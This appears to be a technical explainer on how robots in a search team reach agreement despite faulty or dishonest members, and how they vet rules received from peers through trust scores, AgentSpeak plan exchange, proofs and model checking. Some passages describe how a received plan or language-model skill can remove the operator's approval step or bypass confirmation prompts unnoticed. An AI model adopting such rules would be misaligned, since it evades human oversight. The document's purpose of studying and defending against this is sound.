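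The method needs a network that is *(2F + 1)-robust*: for any two separate groups of machines, at least one group contains a machine that hears at least 2*F* + 1 machines outside its own group. With *F* = 1, that machine must hear three outsiders, but in the example each machine hears only one on the other floor. Five machines that all hear one another meet the condition. The smaller of any two groups has at most two members, so each of them hears at least three outsiders. At least two of those outsiders are honest and the machine discards at most one of them, so an honest outside value always remains to bring the groups' values closer.

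According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), this condition is sufficient if no machine has more than *F* malicious neighbours. A weaker condition, which also counts how many machines have enough outside contacts, is necessary and sufficient if the whole network has at most *F* malicious members. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that a sparser network is enough if machines relay values over several steps. A search team would still struggle to guarantee either condition, because links break and re-form as machines move behind walls, and checking a large network for robustness takes a lot of computation.

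### Agreement with and without signatures

A dishonest machine may also tell different members different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. They proved that with unsigned messages, agreement can be guaranteed only if more than two thirds of the members are sound.

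If one of three machines lies, the two honest ones can end up doing different things. Suppose drone A has to tell a rover and drone B whether to continue or turn back, and the two then compare what they heard. The rover hears "continue" from drone A, but drone B reports that drone A said "turn back". Either drone B is lying or drone A gave them different orders. The rover can't tell which, and it has to follow the order it received because drone A may be honest. But if drone A is the liar, drone B can't tell who lied either, so it follows its own order and turns back while the rover continues.

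The same argument applies to nine machines with three liars if we treat each group of three as a single machine. When there is only one liar, adding a fourth machine solves the problem. Each of the three receivers compares three versions of the order sent by drone A and takes the majority. If drone A is honest, at least two of the three versions are true. If drone A is dishonest, it is the only liar, so the three receivers all compare the same versions and make the same choice.

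With signatures, drone B can no longer invent an order from drone A. If drone B shows the rover a signed "turn back" and the rover holds a signed "continue", drone A must have signed both, and both machines can prove it. With enough rounds of relaying, the honest members can agree on what a sender signed, however many others are dishonest. Each machine needs its own key rather than one shared by the team. Messages must also arrive within a known time, which is hard to guarantee when machines are behind concrete.

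The members can agree on what drone A signed even if its report is false. If they vote on whose report to accept, the honest members must still outnumber those that send false reports.

### Radio evidence and a dishonest majority

A further limit applies when messages pass through relays. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, quote the classic result that the number of malicious machines must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate routes between its worst-connected pair of machines. If a message takes four separate routes and malicious machines falsify it on two of them, the receiver gets two true copies and two false ones and can't tell by counting which are true.

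Yemini and colleagues overcome this limit by adding evidence from outside the messages' content. As in crowd vetting, the receiver gets a trust reading from 0 to 1 with each message, for example from the radio signal, and ignores a neighbour whose readings average below 0.5. The machines watch one another for a while before they start averaging their reports, so that most of the liars are already being ignored.

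In simulations, 15 honest machines faced up to 30 malicious ones, each connected to every honest machine. Classic methods could have guaranteed agreement with at most two malicious machines. The readings only weakly distinguished the two groups, averaging 0.55 for honest machines and 0.45 for malicious ones. Even so, after 100 rounds of observation, 30 malicious machines had only a limited effect on the agreed value, and after 150 rounds the effect was negligible.

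The classic result still holds for machines that have only the messages to judge by. Like other radio checks, the new method also does not detect compromised drones that use their own names, and these drones could still control the outcome if they were in the majority.

Trust evidence can also help with yes-or-no questions. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, had robots drive around a model road network and report whether their stretch of road was congested. A central computer received one report from each robot, with a trust value from its Wi-Fi signal. They tested two methods:

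- The two-stage method first removes the robots that appear untrustworthy, then combines the remaining reports in a weighted vote. It needs an upper limit on the share of malicious robots.
- The joint method considers the reports and the trust values together and finds the most likely combination of who is lying, how often they lie and whether the road is congested. It needs no such limit but takes more computation.

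With 11 robots, most of them malicious, the two-stage method was wrong 30.5% of the time and the joint method 29.0%. That is a useful result from a single round of reports, but an error rate of about 30% is too high for a rover working in a building with a gas leak.

Cavorsi and colleagues also worked out when the two-stage method stops being useful. Suppose the radio check accepts 80% of honest robots and 20% of malicious ones. In a group of 20 honest and 80 malicious robots, it accepts 16 of each. If honest robots never err and malicious ones always send false reports, the accepted reports cancel out. With a higher proportion of malicious robots, the method rejects every report and relies on how common congestion normally is.

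If most of the group is malicious, scoring robots by how often they agree with the group's final decision marks the honest ones as unreliable. The rover should therefore base its trust scores on its own measurements where it can, rather than on the outcome of a vote.

### Attackers that pause, and robots that hold back

A fixed trust threshold of 0.5 works against machines that attack all the time. Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, considered attackers that vary how often they attack and look honest in between. In their simulations, trust readings averaged 0.7 for honest behaviour and 0.3 for an attack. A machine that attacks 30% of the time averages 0.58, so the fixed threshold never excludes it.

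Their solution compares neighbours with one another. Each machine adds up the readings for every neighbour, finds the neighbour with the highest total, and excludes any that fall too far behind it. In the simulations, the allowed gap after *n* readings was:

*allowed gap = √(1.005 × n × ln n)*

Chance differences between honest neighbours usually stay below this threshold, while the gap to a regular attacker grows in proportion to *n* and eventually exceeds it. With the averages above, that takes about 18 rounds if the machine always attacks, 120 if it attacks half the time and 420 if it attacks 30% of the time.

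In simulations with 20 honest and 30 malicious machines, the honest machines recognised constant attackers after about 20 rounds on average. Attackers that were active half the time took longer to recognise and moved the agreed value further from the correct one. The proof that honest machines eventually classify every neighbour correctly requires attackers to keep attacking often enough, so it doesn't cover a machine that sends correct messages all day and then one false message at the worst moment.

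Watching first and averaging later also raises the question of how long to watch. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let robots start at once but hold back while they are unsure whom to trust:

*new value = λ × own starting value + (1 − λ) × average of own and trusted neighbours' values*

The number λ starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as evidence accumulates. Suppose the rover still wrongly trusts the machine that sends 180, so the average is 108.2. With λ = 0.9, its new heading is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 108.2 ≈ 91.8. By the time λ is small, the rover has probably excluded the dishonest machine.

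Ballotta and colleagues simulated two lines of ten honest vehicles that had to agree on a speed while merging. Ten malicious vehicles all reported the maximum speed of 40. The trust readings were misleading about 35% of the time for honest vehicles and 40% for malicious ones. Over 1,000 runs, the honest vehicles ended an average of 0.027 from the correct speed with the new method, compared with 0.14 with an older method in which they watched for 200 rounds before starting. The two methods failed in a similar share of runs, but the new method's failures were milder, with an average error of 0.58 instead of 4.1. When the vehicles watched for only 100 rounds, the older method almost always failed.

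If λ shrinks slowly, the result is more accurate but takes longer to reach. In this design, somebody has to choose that rate for the whole team in advance, without knowing how good the trust readings will be. In the simulations, every message also arrived instantly and without error.

### Votes from machines that share a defect

Most of these calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose three machines each err 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

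*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,*

so a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all the errors come from one shared defect, the three are always wrong together and the vote fails in 10% of cases, just like a single machine.

Partial overlap also makes the vote less reliable. If a shared defect causes half of each machine's errors, the vote of three is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding machines doesn't solve this. A majority of eleven machines with independent errors would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, but with the shared defect the error rate can't fall below 5%.

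Repeated measurements can have the same problem. Yemini and colleagues warn that radio readings may not be independent if the robots and everything around them stay perfectly still. If the drones land to save power, later readings may repeat the error in the first. Software agents can also copy one another's habits, so agents that began with independent errors may come to make the same ones.

An attacker can exploit identical machines too. Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust*, point out that someone who finds a way into one type of machine can often take over every machine of that type. A limit such as "at most one bad neighbour" then means little. They designed a method for machines that jointly track a changing system, in which a machine that can't measure part of the system itself needs one of these:

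- at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours to learn from, where at most *f* are compromised;
- neighbours of three different types;
- one neighbour that the designer has secured against attack.

Three types are enough because the attacker is assumed to have broken into only one, so the other two are sound. If the attacker may take over any number of machines of that type, only machines of other types or a secured neighbour provide protection. Mitra and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, but each machine must know its neighbours' true types. Attestation could help by showing which drones run the same software, so that the rover can count their votes as one. Different software doesn't prove independence, though, because two programs may share a library or rely on the same model of sensor.

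Independence matters most when machines vote on a rule. Suppose a drone's software approves 90% of good rules and 10% of bad ones, and drone A's corridor rule is as likely to be good as bad. One approval raises the probability that the rule is good to 90%. Three independent approvals would raise it to 99.9%. But if all three drones run the same software and judge the rule from the same information, they give the same verdict, and the probability stays at 90%.

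Even that is too high if the software overlooks a relevant condition. If a program written for flying machines never checks for a condition about the floor, its approval is no evidence about the danger of holes, however many drones repeat it. The rover would learn more from one tracked robot with different software, or from the operator.

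## How a rule passes from one machine to another

Drone A's corridor rule has so far been an English sentence. To send it, the drone needs a form that the software on both machines can run. AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans, provides this form and a set of messages for exchanging it. Anand Rao introduced the language in 1996. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defined what an agent does with each type of message it receives.

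### The corridor rule as an AgentSpeak plan

An AgentSpeak rule is a BDI plan with the usual trigger, context and body. In the notation of Jason, an open-source program that runs AgentSpeak agents, drone A's rule could look like this:

```
@corridor
+!enter(C) : gas(C,G) & G < 10 & width(C,W) & W > 0.8
   <- go_into(C).
```

The first line is a label. The trigger, `+!enter(C)`, makes the plan relevant when the machine acquires the goal of entering some corridor C. The context, between the colon and the arrow, holds if the machine believes that the gas reading in C is below 10 and the width of C is above 0.8. The body, after the arrow, is a single action.

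The capital letters are variables, and Jason fills them in from the rover's beliefs each time the rover has the goal of entering a corridor. A plan can therefore control an AgentSpeak agent as soon as it is stored in the agent's library.

The rover's own plan for entering a corridor includes a step that requests the operator's approval. Drone A's plan lacks that step, but it does not contain the words "without asking the operator", so a filter that searched incoming plans for mentions of the operator would find nothing.

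With drone A's plan in its library, the rover has two plans for the same goal. When both contexts hold, a selection function chooses between them. The default function described in the program's manual, *Jason* (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), takes the first plan on the list. According to Jason's *Class PlanLibrary*, a program can add a new plan at the beginning or the end of the library, so the position of drone A's plan can determine whether the rover asks the operator. Even if drone A's plan were at the end, the rover would use it whenever its own plan did not apply, for example because that plan's context required radio contact and the rover had none.

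### The tell-how message

Drone A sends the plan in a "tell-how" message. Every AgentSpeak message has an identifier, the sender's name, a type and some content. The rover handles it in three steps:

1. At the start of a reasoning cycle, it takes one message from its inbox.
2. It calls an acceptance function on the sender, the type and the content, which returns true or false.
3. If the result is false, it deletes the message and does nothing else. If the result is true, it adds the plans to its library.

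*new library = old library ∪ received plans*

The rover then picks an event and looks for matching plans in the enlarged library, so a newly accepted plan can determine what the rover does in the same cycle.

All the protection comes from the acceptance function, which AgentSpeak leaves the designer to write. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the function could check whether the sender of a statement is a relevant source of information, and whether the sender of a request has enough authority over the receiver. For plans, they require only that the receiver trust the source. If the designer writes no function, the software uses its default. In the February 2007 release of Jason, the default returned true for every message, with the comment "docile and benevolent agent". A rover that ran this version unchanged would have adopted any plan from anyone who could send it a message.

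The function also relies on the sender's name, which the communication system fills in. Vieira and colleagues leave that system out of their definitions, so the designer has to make sure the rover verifies signatures before it calls the function. A verified sender can still send a bad plan. Williams warns in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Lecture 22* that Jason's acceptance filter and its precise rules for interpreting messages offer no protection from liars.

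A yes-or-no answer is also too coarse for the rover's trust levels, which send a rule from a level 1 sender to the operator and an authorised rule from a level 3 sender to further tests. The acceptance function allows neither outcome, because "true" puts the plan to work at once. According to Jason's documentation, programmers can redefine what each message type does. The designer could therefore make "tell-how" store the plan as plain data, which Jason can't run, until the plan has passed its pre-adoption tests.

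Redefining the message could fix another omission. When the rover accepts a new belief, this creates an event that can trigger another of its plans, such as one that notifies the operator. In the published definitions, accepting a plan creates no event, so the rover can change how it makes decisions without being prompted to report it.

### Keeping a record of who supplied a plan

AgentSpeak agents record where their beliefs came from. The rover stores a gas reading reported by drone C with drone C's name, and marks what its own sensors detect as "percept". A plan's context can then require a particular source. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a plan applies only if the agent itself saw a drowning person, not if a passer-by reported one. The rover could likewise have a plan that requires a gas reading from its own sensor.

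The published semantics does not record where a plan came from. Once drone A's plan is in the library, nothing distinguishes it from the plans the rover's designers wrote. If the operator later discovers that somebody tampered with drone A, the rover can't identify the plans that came from it. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that Jason overcomes it by attaching information to a plan's label. In an example from Jason's *Class remove_plan*, a plan from an agent named Bob has the label `l1[source(bob)]`, and a program can delete it by giving the label and the agent's name.

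This record has a weakness when plans travel through several machines. If a second sender supplies an identical plan, Jason keeps one copy and adds the second sender's name to it. Removing the plan for one sender then removes only that sender's name, and the plan stays. This makes sense if drones A and B worked out the rule independently. But if drone B only forwarded drone A's plan, the rover can remove everything it received from drone A and still apply the rule, because drone B's name is still on it. The label normally names the machine that sent the plan, while full provenance would require the whole chain of senders. Vieira and colleagues leave such chains out of their semantics, even for beliefs.

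### Asking for plans and withdrawing them

A machine can also ask for a plan it lacks. Suppose the rover has to cross a flooded room and has no plan for it. It sends another robot an "ask-how" message that names the trigger. The other robot replies with every plan it has for that trigger, whether or not the plan's context currently holds. If it has none, it replies with an empty set. Meanwhile, the rover suspends the task and works on other tasks.

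Under the published semantics, the plans in the reply join the rover's library as soon as the acceptance function approves them. Jason instead puts them in a variable, and the rover's program has to add them to the library itself. This is safer because the designer can have the program check the plans before adding them. Asking for plans is also safer than accepting unsolicited ones, since the rover chooses the source, the subject and the time. But if the rover refuses a reply under the published rules, it deletes the message and nothing restarts the task that was waiting for it. Vieira and colleagues leave time limits for such cases to the underlying software.

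In a 2004 proposal by Ancona, Mascardi and colleagues for controlling plan exchange, the programmer specifies which events justify asking for a plan, which plans an agent will share, and what happens to a plan after its use. An agent could, for example, discard a borrowed plan after one use, which would make the plan's effect closer to that of a request than of a lasting rule.

The supplier withdraws a plan by sending an "untell-how" message, for example after drone A finds a hole in a corridor floor. Deletion can be as dangerous as addition, because under the published semantics any sender that passes the acceptance function can delete any plan in the library, including one the designers wrote to back the rover out of an area with gas. Jason's labels can be used to restrict each sender to the plans it supplied. A deletion may also come too late for the corridor the rover is in, because the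 agent executes a copy of the plan made when it committed to the action.

### Rules on a shared blackboard

A team can also keep a single set of rules in a common store, which computer scientists call a blackboard. Straub and Reza (2015), in *A Blackboard-style decision-making system for multi-tier craft control and its evaluation*, designed one for satellites, aircraft and ground vehicles that explore a planet together. Their blackboard holds facts, rules and actions. Rules derive new facts from existing ones, and actions give a craft a task, such as taking a measurement, which may produce more facts. For example, if a test is positive in one place, a rule may add the fact that there was water there. If several places had water, another rule may add the fact that they form a dried-up stream bed.

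Any craft may post facts to the blackboard, and a rule there can combine facts from different kinds of craft. In the damaged building, drone C could post the gas reading and the rover could post a scan of the floor. A rule on the blackboard would then use both to determine whether corridor 3 is passable. Drone A would not need to send its rule to any other craft.

Straub and Reza tested two ways of reaching a goal on 100 random networks, each with 1,000 facts, 1,000 rules and 1,000 actions. A simple method ran every rule and action whose conditions held until it reached the goal. A planning method first looked for the most efficient route. Planning took about four times as much computation, but its routes averaged fewer than ten steps, while the simple method ran about 1,136 actions. The shorter routes save a lot of effort if each action means driving somewhere. The test measured only efficiency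 and did not include craft that post false facts or bad rules.

A blackboard makes corrections easy because the operator can change a rule once for the whole team. But a bad rule spreads just as easily, and a rover behind concrete can lose access to all the rules at once. Straub and Reza left a version distributed over several craft for later work, and planned for each craft to keep its network of rules to itself to save radio time. In *A Localized Autonomous Control Algorithm For Robots With Heterogeneous Capabilities*, Straub (2016) developed a version in which higher-level craft provide information and goals while lower-level craft make their own decisions. Members of such a team can cooperate by exchanging facts and requests, without adopting one another's rules.

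### Mission plans that robots can check without reading

An AgentSpeak plan is readable by whoever receives it, which is a drawback if an opponent may capture a robot and learn the whole mission. Castello Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms*, protect the mission with a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. For a mission with four steps, the operator computes:

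*h₁ = hash(step 1), h₂ = hash(step 2), h₃ = hash(step 3), h₄ = hash(step 4)*

*h₁₂ = hash(h₁ + h₂), h₃₄ = hash(h₃ + h₄)*

*root = hash(h₁₂ + h₃₄)*

The plus signs again mean joining end to end. Suppose one robot has learned what step 3 is, and another has only the root. The first robot sends h₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The second hashes h₃ with h₄, hashes h₁₂ with the result, and checks that it gets the root. This confirms that h₃ belongs to the mission without revealing what step 3 involves. Any change to step 3 would change h₃ and make the check fail. The proof stays short even for long missions. With 1,024 steps, it contains the step's own hash and ten others, or 352 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes.

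Castello Ferrer and colleagues tried this in simulation and with real robots on a grid of 25 cells, each half a metre wide. In one mission, the robots had to find and occupy the cells that formed a maze, and in the other, deliver coloured objects to the centre in the right order. They completed both without explicit knowledge of the overall goal. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020) replaces the tree with a graph, in which each path is one possible course of the mission. An operator could use this for branching instructions, such as "if corridor 3 is blocked, try corridor 4". In a trial navigation mission, the encoding had little effect on the robot's behaviour.

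The secrecy depends on how hard the steps are to guess. If a step is just one of 25 cells, a robot can hash all 25 and compare the results with the tree. Also, if a robot could have copied the hashes from somewhere else, the proof doesn't show that it knows the step.

For decision rules, the bigger problem is that a robot can't inspect a rule that is hidden from it. A rover that sees only the hash of the corridor rule can confirm that the operator included it, but can't tell that the rule has no condition about the floor. Merkle trees therefore suit orders that the operator has already checked for each robot. They are poorly suited to rules that a drone works out during the search, because each new rule would require a new tree and root.

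### Skills for language-model agents

Agents that run on language models exchange skills, which are looser than plans. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder that contains a document named SKILL.md and any scripts and data the skill's author adds. When an agent loads the skill, it treats the document as instructions and can run the scripts. To install a skill, a user only has to copy the folder to the right place. The skill can then use whatever files, network connections and passwords the agent already has. Pandey and colleagues cite a count of 238,180 different skills by March 2026.

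As a skill, the corridor rule might read: "Before entering a corridor, check the gas. If the level is low and there is enough room, go in. There is no need to ask the operator." The skill could include exact numbers, but the format doesn't require them. Jason evaluates `G < 10` as true or false, while a language model has to interpret "low", and two models may interpret it differently.

Ordinary language also has an advantage, because a language model that reads the skill may infer that a rover needs a floor, whereas Jason checks only the conditions written in the plan. A designer can't count on this, though, since the model may equally well follow the text literally.

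The format does little to make authors state when a skill is safe to use. They may list tools at the top of the document to approve them in advance. In at least one major agent, this removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools, but every other tool remains available. Requirements about the agent's environment go into an optional free-text field, which no program can check against the skill's contents. An author who wanted to say that a skill was written for a drone 0.4 m wide would have to put this there or in the instructions, and hope that the receiving model took it into account.

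Pandey and colleagues examined skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770, or about 13%, listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill's files could do. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found the opposite error, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Developers had a reason to request permissions because an app couldn't use them otherwise, whereas a skill can use tools its author never listed, so the author loses nothing by leaving them out.

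### What honest machines can lose in transfer

Even if drone A is honest, its signature is valid and its plan reaches the rover unchanged, the rule can still mean something different to the rover than to drone A.

The plan's `G < 10` has no unit. Drone A measures gas as a percentage of the explosive limit, but the rover's software might store it as a percentage of the air by volume. Methane at its explosive limit would then give a reading of about 5, which is below 10, so the rover would enter. The correct threshold in the rover's units would be 0.5. If the rover used parts per million, the correct threshold would be 5,000, and a limit of 10 would keep it out of corridors that are safe by drone A's threshold. The operator would probably notice if the rover stayed out of safe corridors, but might not notice that it was entering dangerous ones until it was lost.

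Names can cause similar trouble, because AgentSpeak matches them by spelling, not meaning. If the rover's software uses "breadth" where drone A's uses "width", the plan never applies. If both use "width", but it stands for the narrowest measured gap in the drone's software and the distance between the walls on a building plan in the rover's, the plan applies even in corridors where rubble has left no room.

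Even a condition about the floor can be less informative for another machine. Suppose drone A had added `not hole(C)` to the context. In AgentSpeak, this condition is true whenever the machine has no belief that there is a hole. Having no such belief is good evidence that the floor is intact for a drone whose camera always points at the floor, but it is no evidence for a rover that hasn't looked. Jason offers a stricter form, `~hole(C)`, which holds only if the machine explicitly believes that there is no hole.

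Numbers that are right for the sender may be wrong for a receiver with a different body or sensors. Suppose drone A's gas sensor is accurate to within 1 percentage point and the rover's to within 4. If the drone's sensor reads below 10%, the true value is below 11%, but the rover would need a reading below 7% for the same guarantee. The width limit has the same problem. If drone A is 0.4 m across, a 0.8 m gap leaves it 20 cm on each side, but leaves the 0.75 m rover only 2.5 cm.

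Some conditions depend on how the sender moves, and perhaps nobody thought to write them down. Drone A might cross a 20 m corridor in 5 seconds, while the rover needs 100. If the gas starts at 4% of the explosive limit and rises by 0.1 percentage points a second, the drone leaves when the level is 4.5%, but the rover does not leave until it reaches 14%.

A plan can also depend on other plans that were not sent with it. If its body contains a subgoal such as `!keep_exit_clear`, the rover will use its own plan for a goal of that name, which may do something different. If the rover has no such plan, the received plan fails partway, perhaps with the rover already inside.

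Drone A could prevent several of these errors by sending the reasons for its numbers instead of the numbers themselves:

```
@corridor2
+!enter(C) : gas_percent_lel(C,G)[source(percept)]
           & gas_error(E) & G + E < 11
           & narrowest_gap_m(C,W) & my_width_m(B) & W > B + 0.4
           & ~hole(C)
   <- go_into(C).
```

Here the names include the units ("lel" stands for lower explosive limit), and each machine fills in its own sensor error E and width B. The thresholds are still 10% and 0.8 m for drone A, but the same plan gives 7% and 1.15 m for the rover. Both machines must have agreed on the names beforehand. The rover will now wait outside each corridor until it has evidence that the floor is intact, but the plan still has no condition for the time the rover takes to cross.

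## Deciding whether to adopt a received rule

Because even an improved plan from an honest drone can lack a condition, the rover has to examine each rule itself before adopting it. There is no standard procedure for this. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that remedies such as checking rules before use are only beginning to appear. The following order combines tests from several literatures, mainly network security, agent programming, formal verification and control engineering:

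1. origin and freshness;
2. the sender's authority to issue such a rule;
3. shared meaning;
4. fit with the receiver's body and sensors;
5. conflict with standing rules;
6. likely consequences;
7. a trial under a runtime guard;
8. an expiry date and a record for retraction.

The rover stores the rule as plain data until the trial, and stops testing as soon as the rule fails a test. The early tests need little computation, and the later ones depend on them, since simulating a rule is pointless if the rover has misread its units.

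### Drone A's rule in the first five tests

The rule arrives with a valid signature and a timestamp two seconds old. The timestamp shows when drone A sent the rule, but the rover also needs the time of the observations behind it. If drone A learned the rule before a gas pipe broke, the rule is out of date however recent the message is.

The rover next checks whether drone A has the authority to propose the rule. The rule would remove the need for the operator's approval, and only a sender at the top of the rover's trust scale may propose such a change. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design for the hospital robot, a registry lists each mission as issued, active, completed, revoked or expired. The language model also cannot reduce the number of human approvals an action needs by describing the action differently. The rover needs the same protection against misleading descriptions, because drone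 A's plan never mentions the operator. Ordinary program code should classify the rule by its effect, which is to remove an approval step. If the operator has authorised drone A to propose such rules for corridors 1 to 6 until 15:00, the rule goes on to the third test, limited to those corridors and that time.

The rover can check that it and drone A interpret the rule the same way by sending the drone descriptions of a few invented corridors and comparing their answers. If the two machines measure gas in different units, they will disagree about a corridor with methane at half its explosive limit, which exposes the error before the rover moves. With so few cases, the test can still fail to reveal an error that appears only in unusual corridors.

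For the fourth test, the rover needs a list of what each of its actions requires. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists several ways a plausible proposal can fail on a real team: a robot may lack the ability or the energy, the steps may be in the wrong order, or two robots may need the same resource. Driving into a corridor requires an intact floor, some clearance on each side, enough charge to return, and safe air for the whole crossing. Drone A's rule has no condition for the floor, the charge or the crossing time. The rover can find these gaps without knowing how a drone moves, because the missing conditions are on its own list. It can then add those conditions to the rule and adjust the thresholds to 1.15 m and 7%, as before.

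*RESET* (2026) takes a similar approach to sharing skills between robots with different arms and hands. The receiving robot gets a checked simulation of the task, the criterion for success, and the first robot's notes on physical pitfalls. It supplies a description of its own body and practises in the simulation. It reuses a function from the first robot only if the function suits its own arms or hands, and otherwise writes a new one.

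Two rules conflict if some situation meets the conditions of both and they prescribe incompatible actions. A corridor 1.3 m wide with gas at 5% meets the conditions of drone A's rule and of the standing rule to ask the operator first. The standing rule should win unless the operator's authorisation explicitly overrides it. With 200 standing rules, one new rule requires 200 comparisons, but comparing pairs is not always enough. Consider these three rules:

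- stay within radio range;
- leave any room where the gas exceeds 10%;
- never use corridor 2.

The rover can obey any two of the three rules, but it cannot obey all three if gas fills a room whose only exits are corridor 2 and a corridor out of radio range.

Rules on different machines can also clash. In *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems*, Halasz and Buhnova describe a vehicle that speeds up to overtake another. The slower vehicle's software treats this as a threat and speeds up too. The first vehicle slows down in response, both return to their original speeds, and the cycle can start again. Neither set of rules contradicts itself, so checking either vehicle's rules alone would not reveal the problem.

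### How sure the rover needs to be

The remaining tests take more time and computation, so it helps to know how much certainty they must provide. The rover should adopt the rule if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm*

Here *p* is the probability that the rule is sound, meaning that it leads to a safe entry in the corridor at hand. Solving for *p* gives

*p > harm / (benefit + harm).*

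Suppose the benefit of entering a corridor without waiting for the operator is 1 unit and the harm of losing the rover is 200 units. Adopting the rule is then worthwhile only if *p*, the probability that the rule is sound, exceeds 200/201, or about 0.995. If a guard prevents 98% of disasters, the average harm from an unsound rule falls to 4 units, and *p* only has to exceed 4/5, or 0.8.

*Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) derives a comparable threshold for the trust game. One player sends money to another, the amount is multiplied on the way, and the second player returns a share or keeps everything. If the money triples and an honest partner returns half, the first player should send everything when the partner is honest more than two thirds of the time, and nothing when the partner is honest less often. Sending only part of the money is never better. Unlike the player in this game, the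 rover can try the rule under a guard and learn from the result.

A guard also makes it much easier to gather enough evidence. If the rover scores the rule with the Beta formula it uses for trust scores, the rule needs 200 successful uses without a failure to score above 200/201, but only four to score above 0.8.

A machine that adopts a standing rule takes the same risk each time the rule applies. If *p* is 0.995 in every corridor and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 corridors is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. To keep that chance at 0.5% across all 50, *p* would have to be about 0.9999 in each. The benefits also add up, so the average result may still be positive. But a rover that falls into a hole in the third corridor gains nothing from the other 47, and the operator may regard a survivor's death as a loss that no number of searched corridors can justify.

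### Proof-carrying code

The sender can attach a proof to its rule as evidence that the rule is safe, a technique called proof-carrying code. The receiver publishes its safety requirements, the sender finds a proof that the rule meets them, and the receiver checks each step with a small program. Checking a proof is usually easy, even when finding it is hard. The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender, because a correct checker rejects an invalid proof.

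Suppose the rover requires 0.2 m of clearance on each side. A proof must show that no corridor can meet the rule's conditions and still break this requirement. For drone A's original rule and a rover 0.75 m wide, such a corridor would have a width *W* with

*W > 0.8 and (W − 0.75) / 2 < 0.2.*

A width of 0.9 m satisfies both conditions because it leaves only 7.5 cm on each side, so no valid proof exists. If the rule's limit is 1.15 m instead, no width satisfies both, and a short proof can show this. But if the rover's published requirements don't cover the floor, a rule with a valid proof can still send the rover into a hole.

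Researchers have applied the technique to small programs that users load into the core of the Linux operating system. Linux analyses these programs before running them, but it sometimes rejects safe ones because it tracks each value separately. In an example from *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), a program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte space. The analysis finds that the second record starts between byte 0 and byte 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long, so it assumes the record could end at byte 1,600. A 33-step proof shows that the second record must end within the space.

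The system's safety then depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs in an earlier checker, which accepted some proof steps without examining them. They also showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs past it. They built a replacement and proved by machine that it is correct. In tests that included 1,891 separate proofs, the new checker rejected the forgeries, accepted 16 valid proofs that the old one had refused, and was 1.3 times as fast overall. The new checker still relies on other software to state correctly what each proof has to show.

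That statement is harder to get right for a machine that acts in the world. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require a software agent to prove before every action that it will keep to an agreed contract. They show that the contract's constraints hold even for a malicious agent, provided that assumptions about the surrounding system are true, including that the models of what the agent's tools do are accurate. But a proof cannot repair a badly written contract. In their example, a travel contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent can honour it and still book a useless trip. They have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly and efficiently enough for practical use.

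Their design suggests an alternative to proving drone A's rule for all corridors at once. The rover could prove each entry separately, using the width, gas reading and floor scan of the corridor in front of it. Each proof would be easier to find, but the rover would need a new one for every entry.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that the skills language-model agents share should carry proofs that they stay within their stated permissions. "Proof" has a looser meaning in some systems. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, it means a signed record, which is only as reliable as the signer is honest.

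The technique goes back to *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, in which Necula and Lee wanted operating systems to accept programs from untrusted sources. Lee (1996) reports that their software produced proofs for packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, in about 5 to 10 seconds when no programmer had to help.

### Model checking

If drone A sends no proof, the rover's team can use a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one for BDI agents that examines the same code the robot will run. The check runs offline, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

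For the gas rule, the operator's computer would add drone A's plan to a copy of the rover's library and check a requirement such as "the rover never drives into a corridor unless it believes the floor is intact". The checker would find a counterexample, such as a corridor 1.3 m wide with gas at 5% and no belief about the floor. This check can expose what drone A left out because the requirement comes from the rover's designers.

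The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no belief, so ten beliefs give 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion. Designers therefore simplify the model, and may leave out something that matters.

The conclusions of a model checker for agent programs are also about beliefs, which may differ from the facts. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) checked an agent that stops a wheeled robot near obstacles. They proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped, but they set no time limit. The program itself adds the belief "stopped" after sending the stop command, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed.

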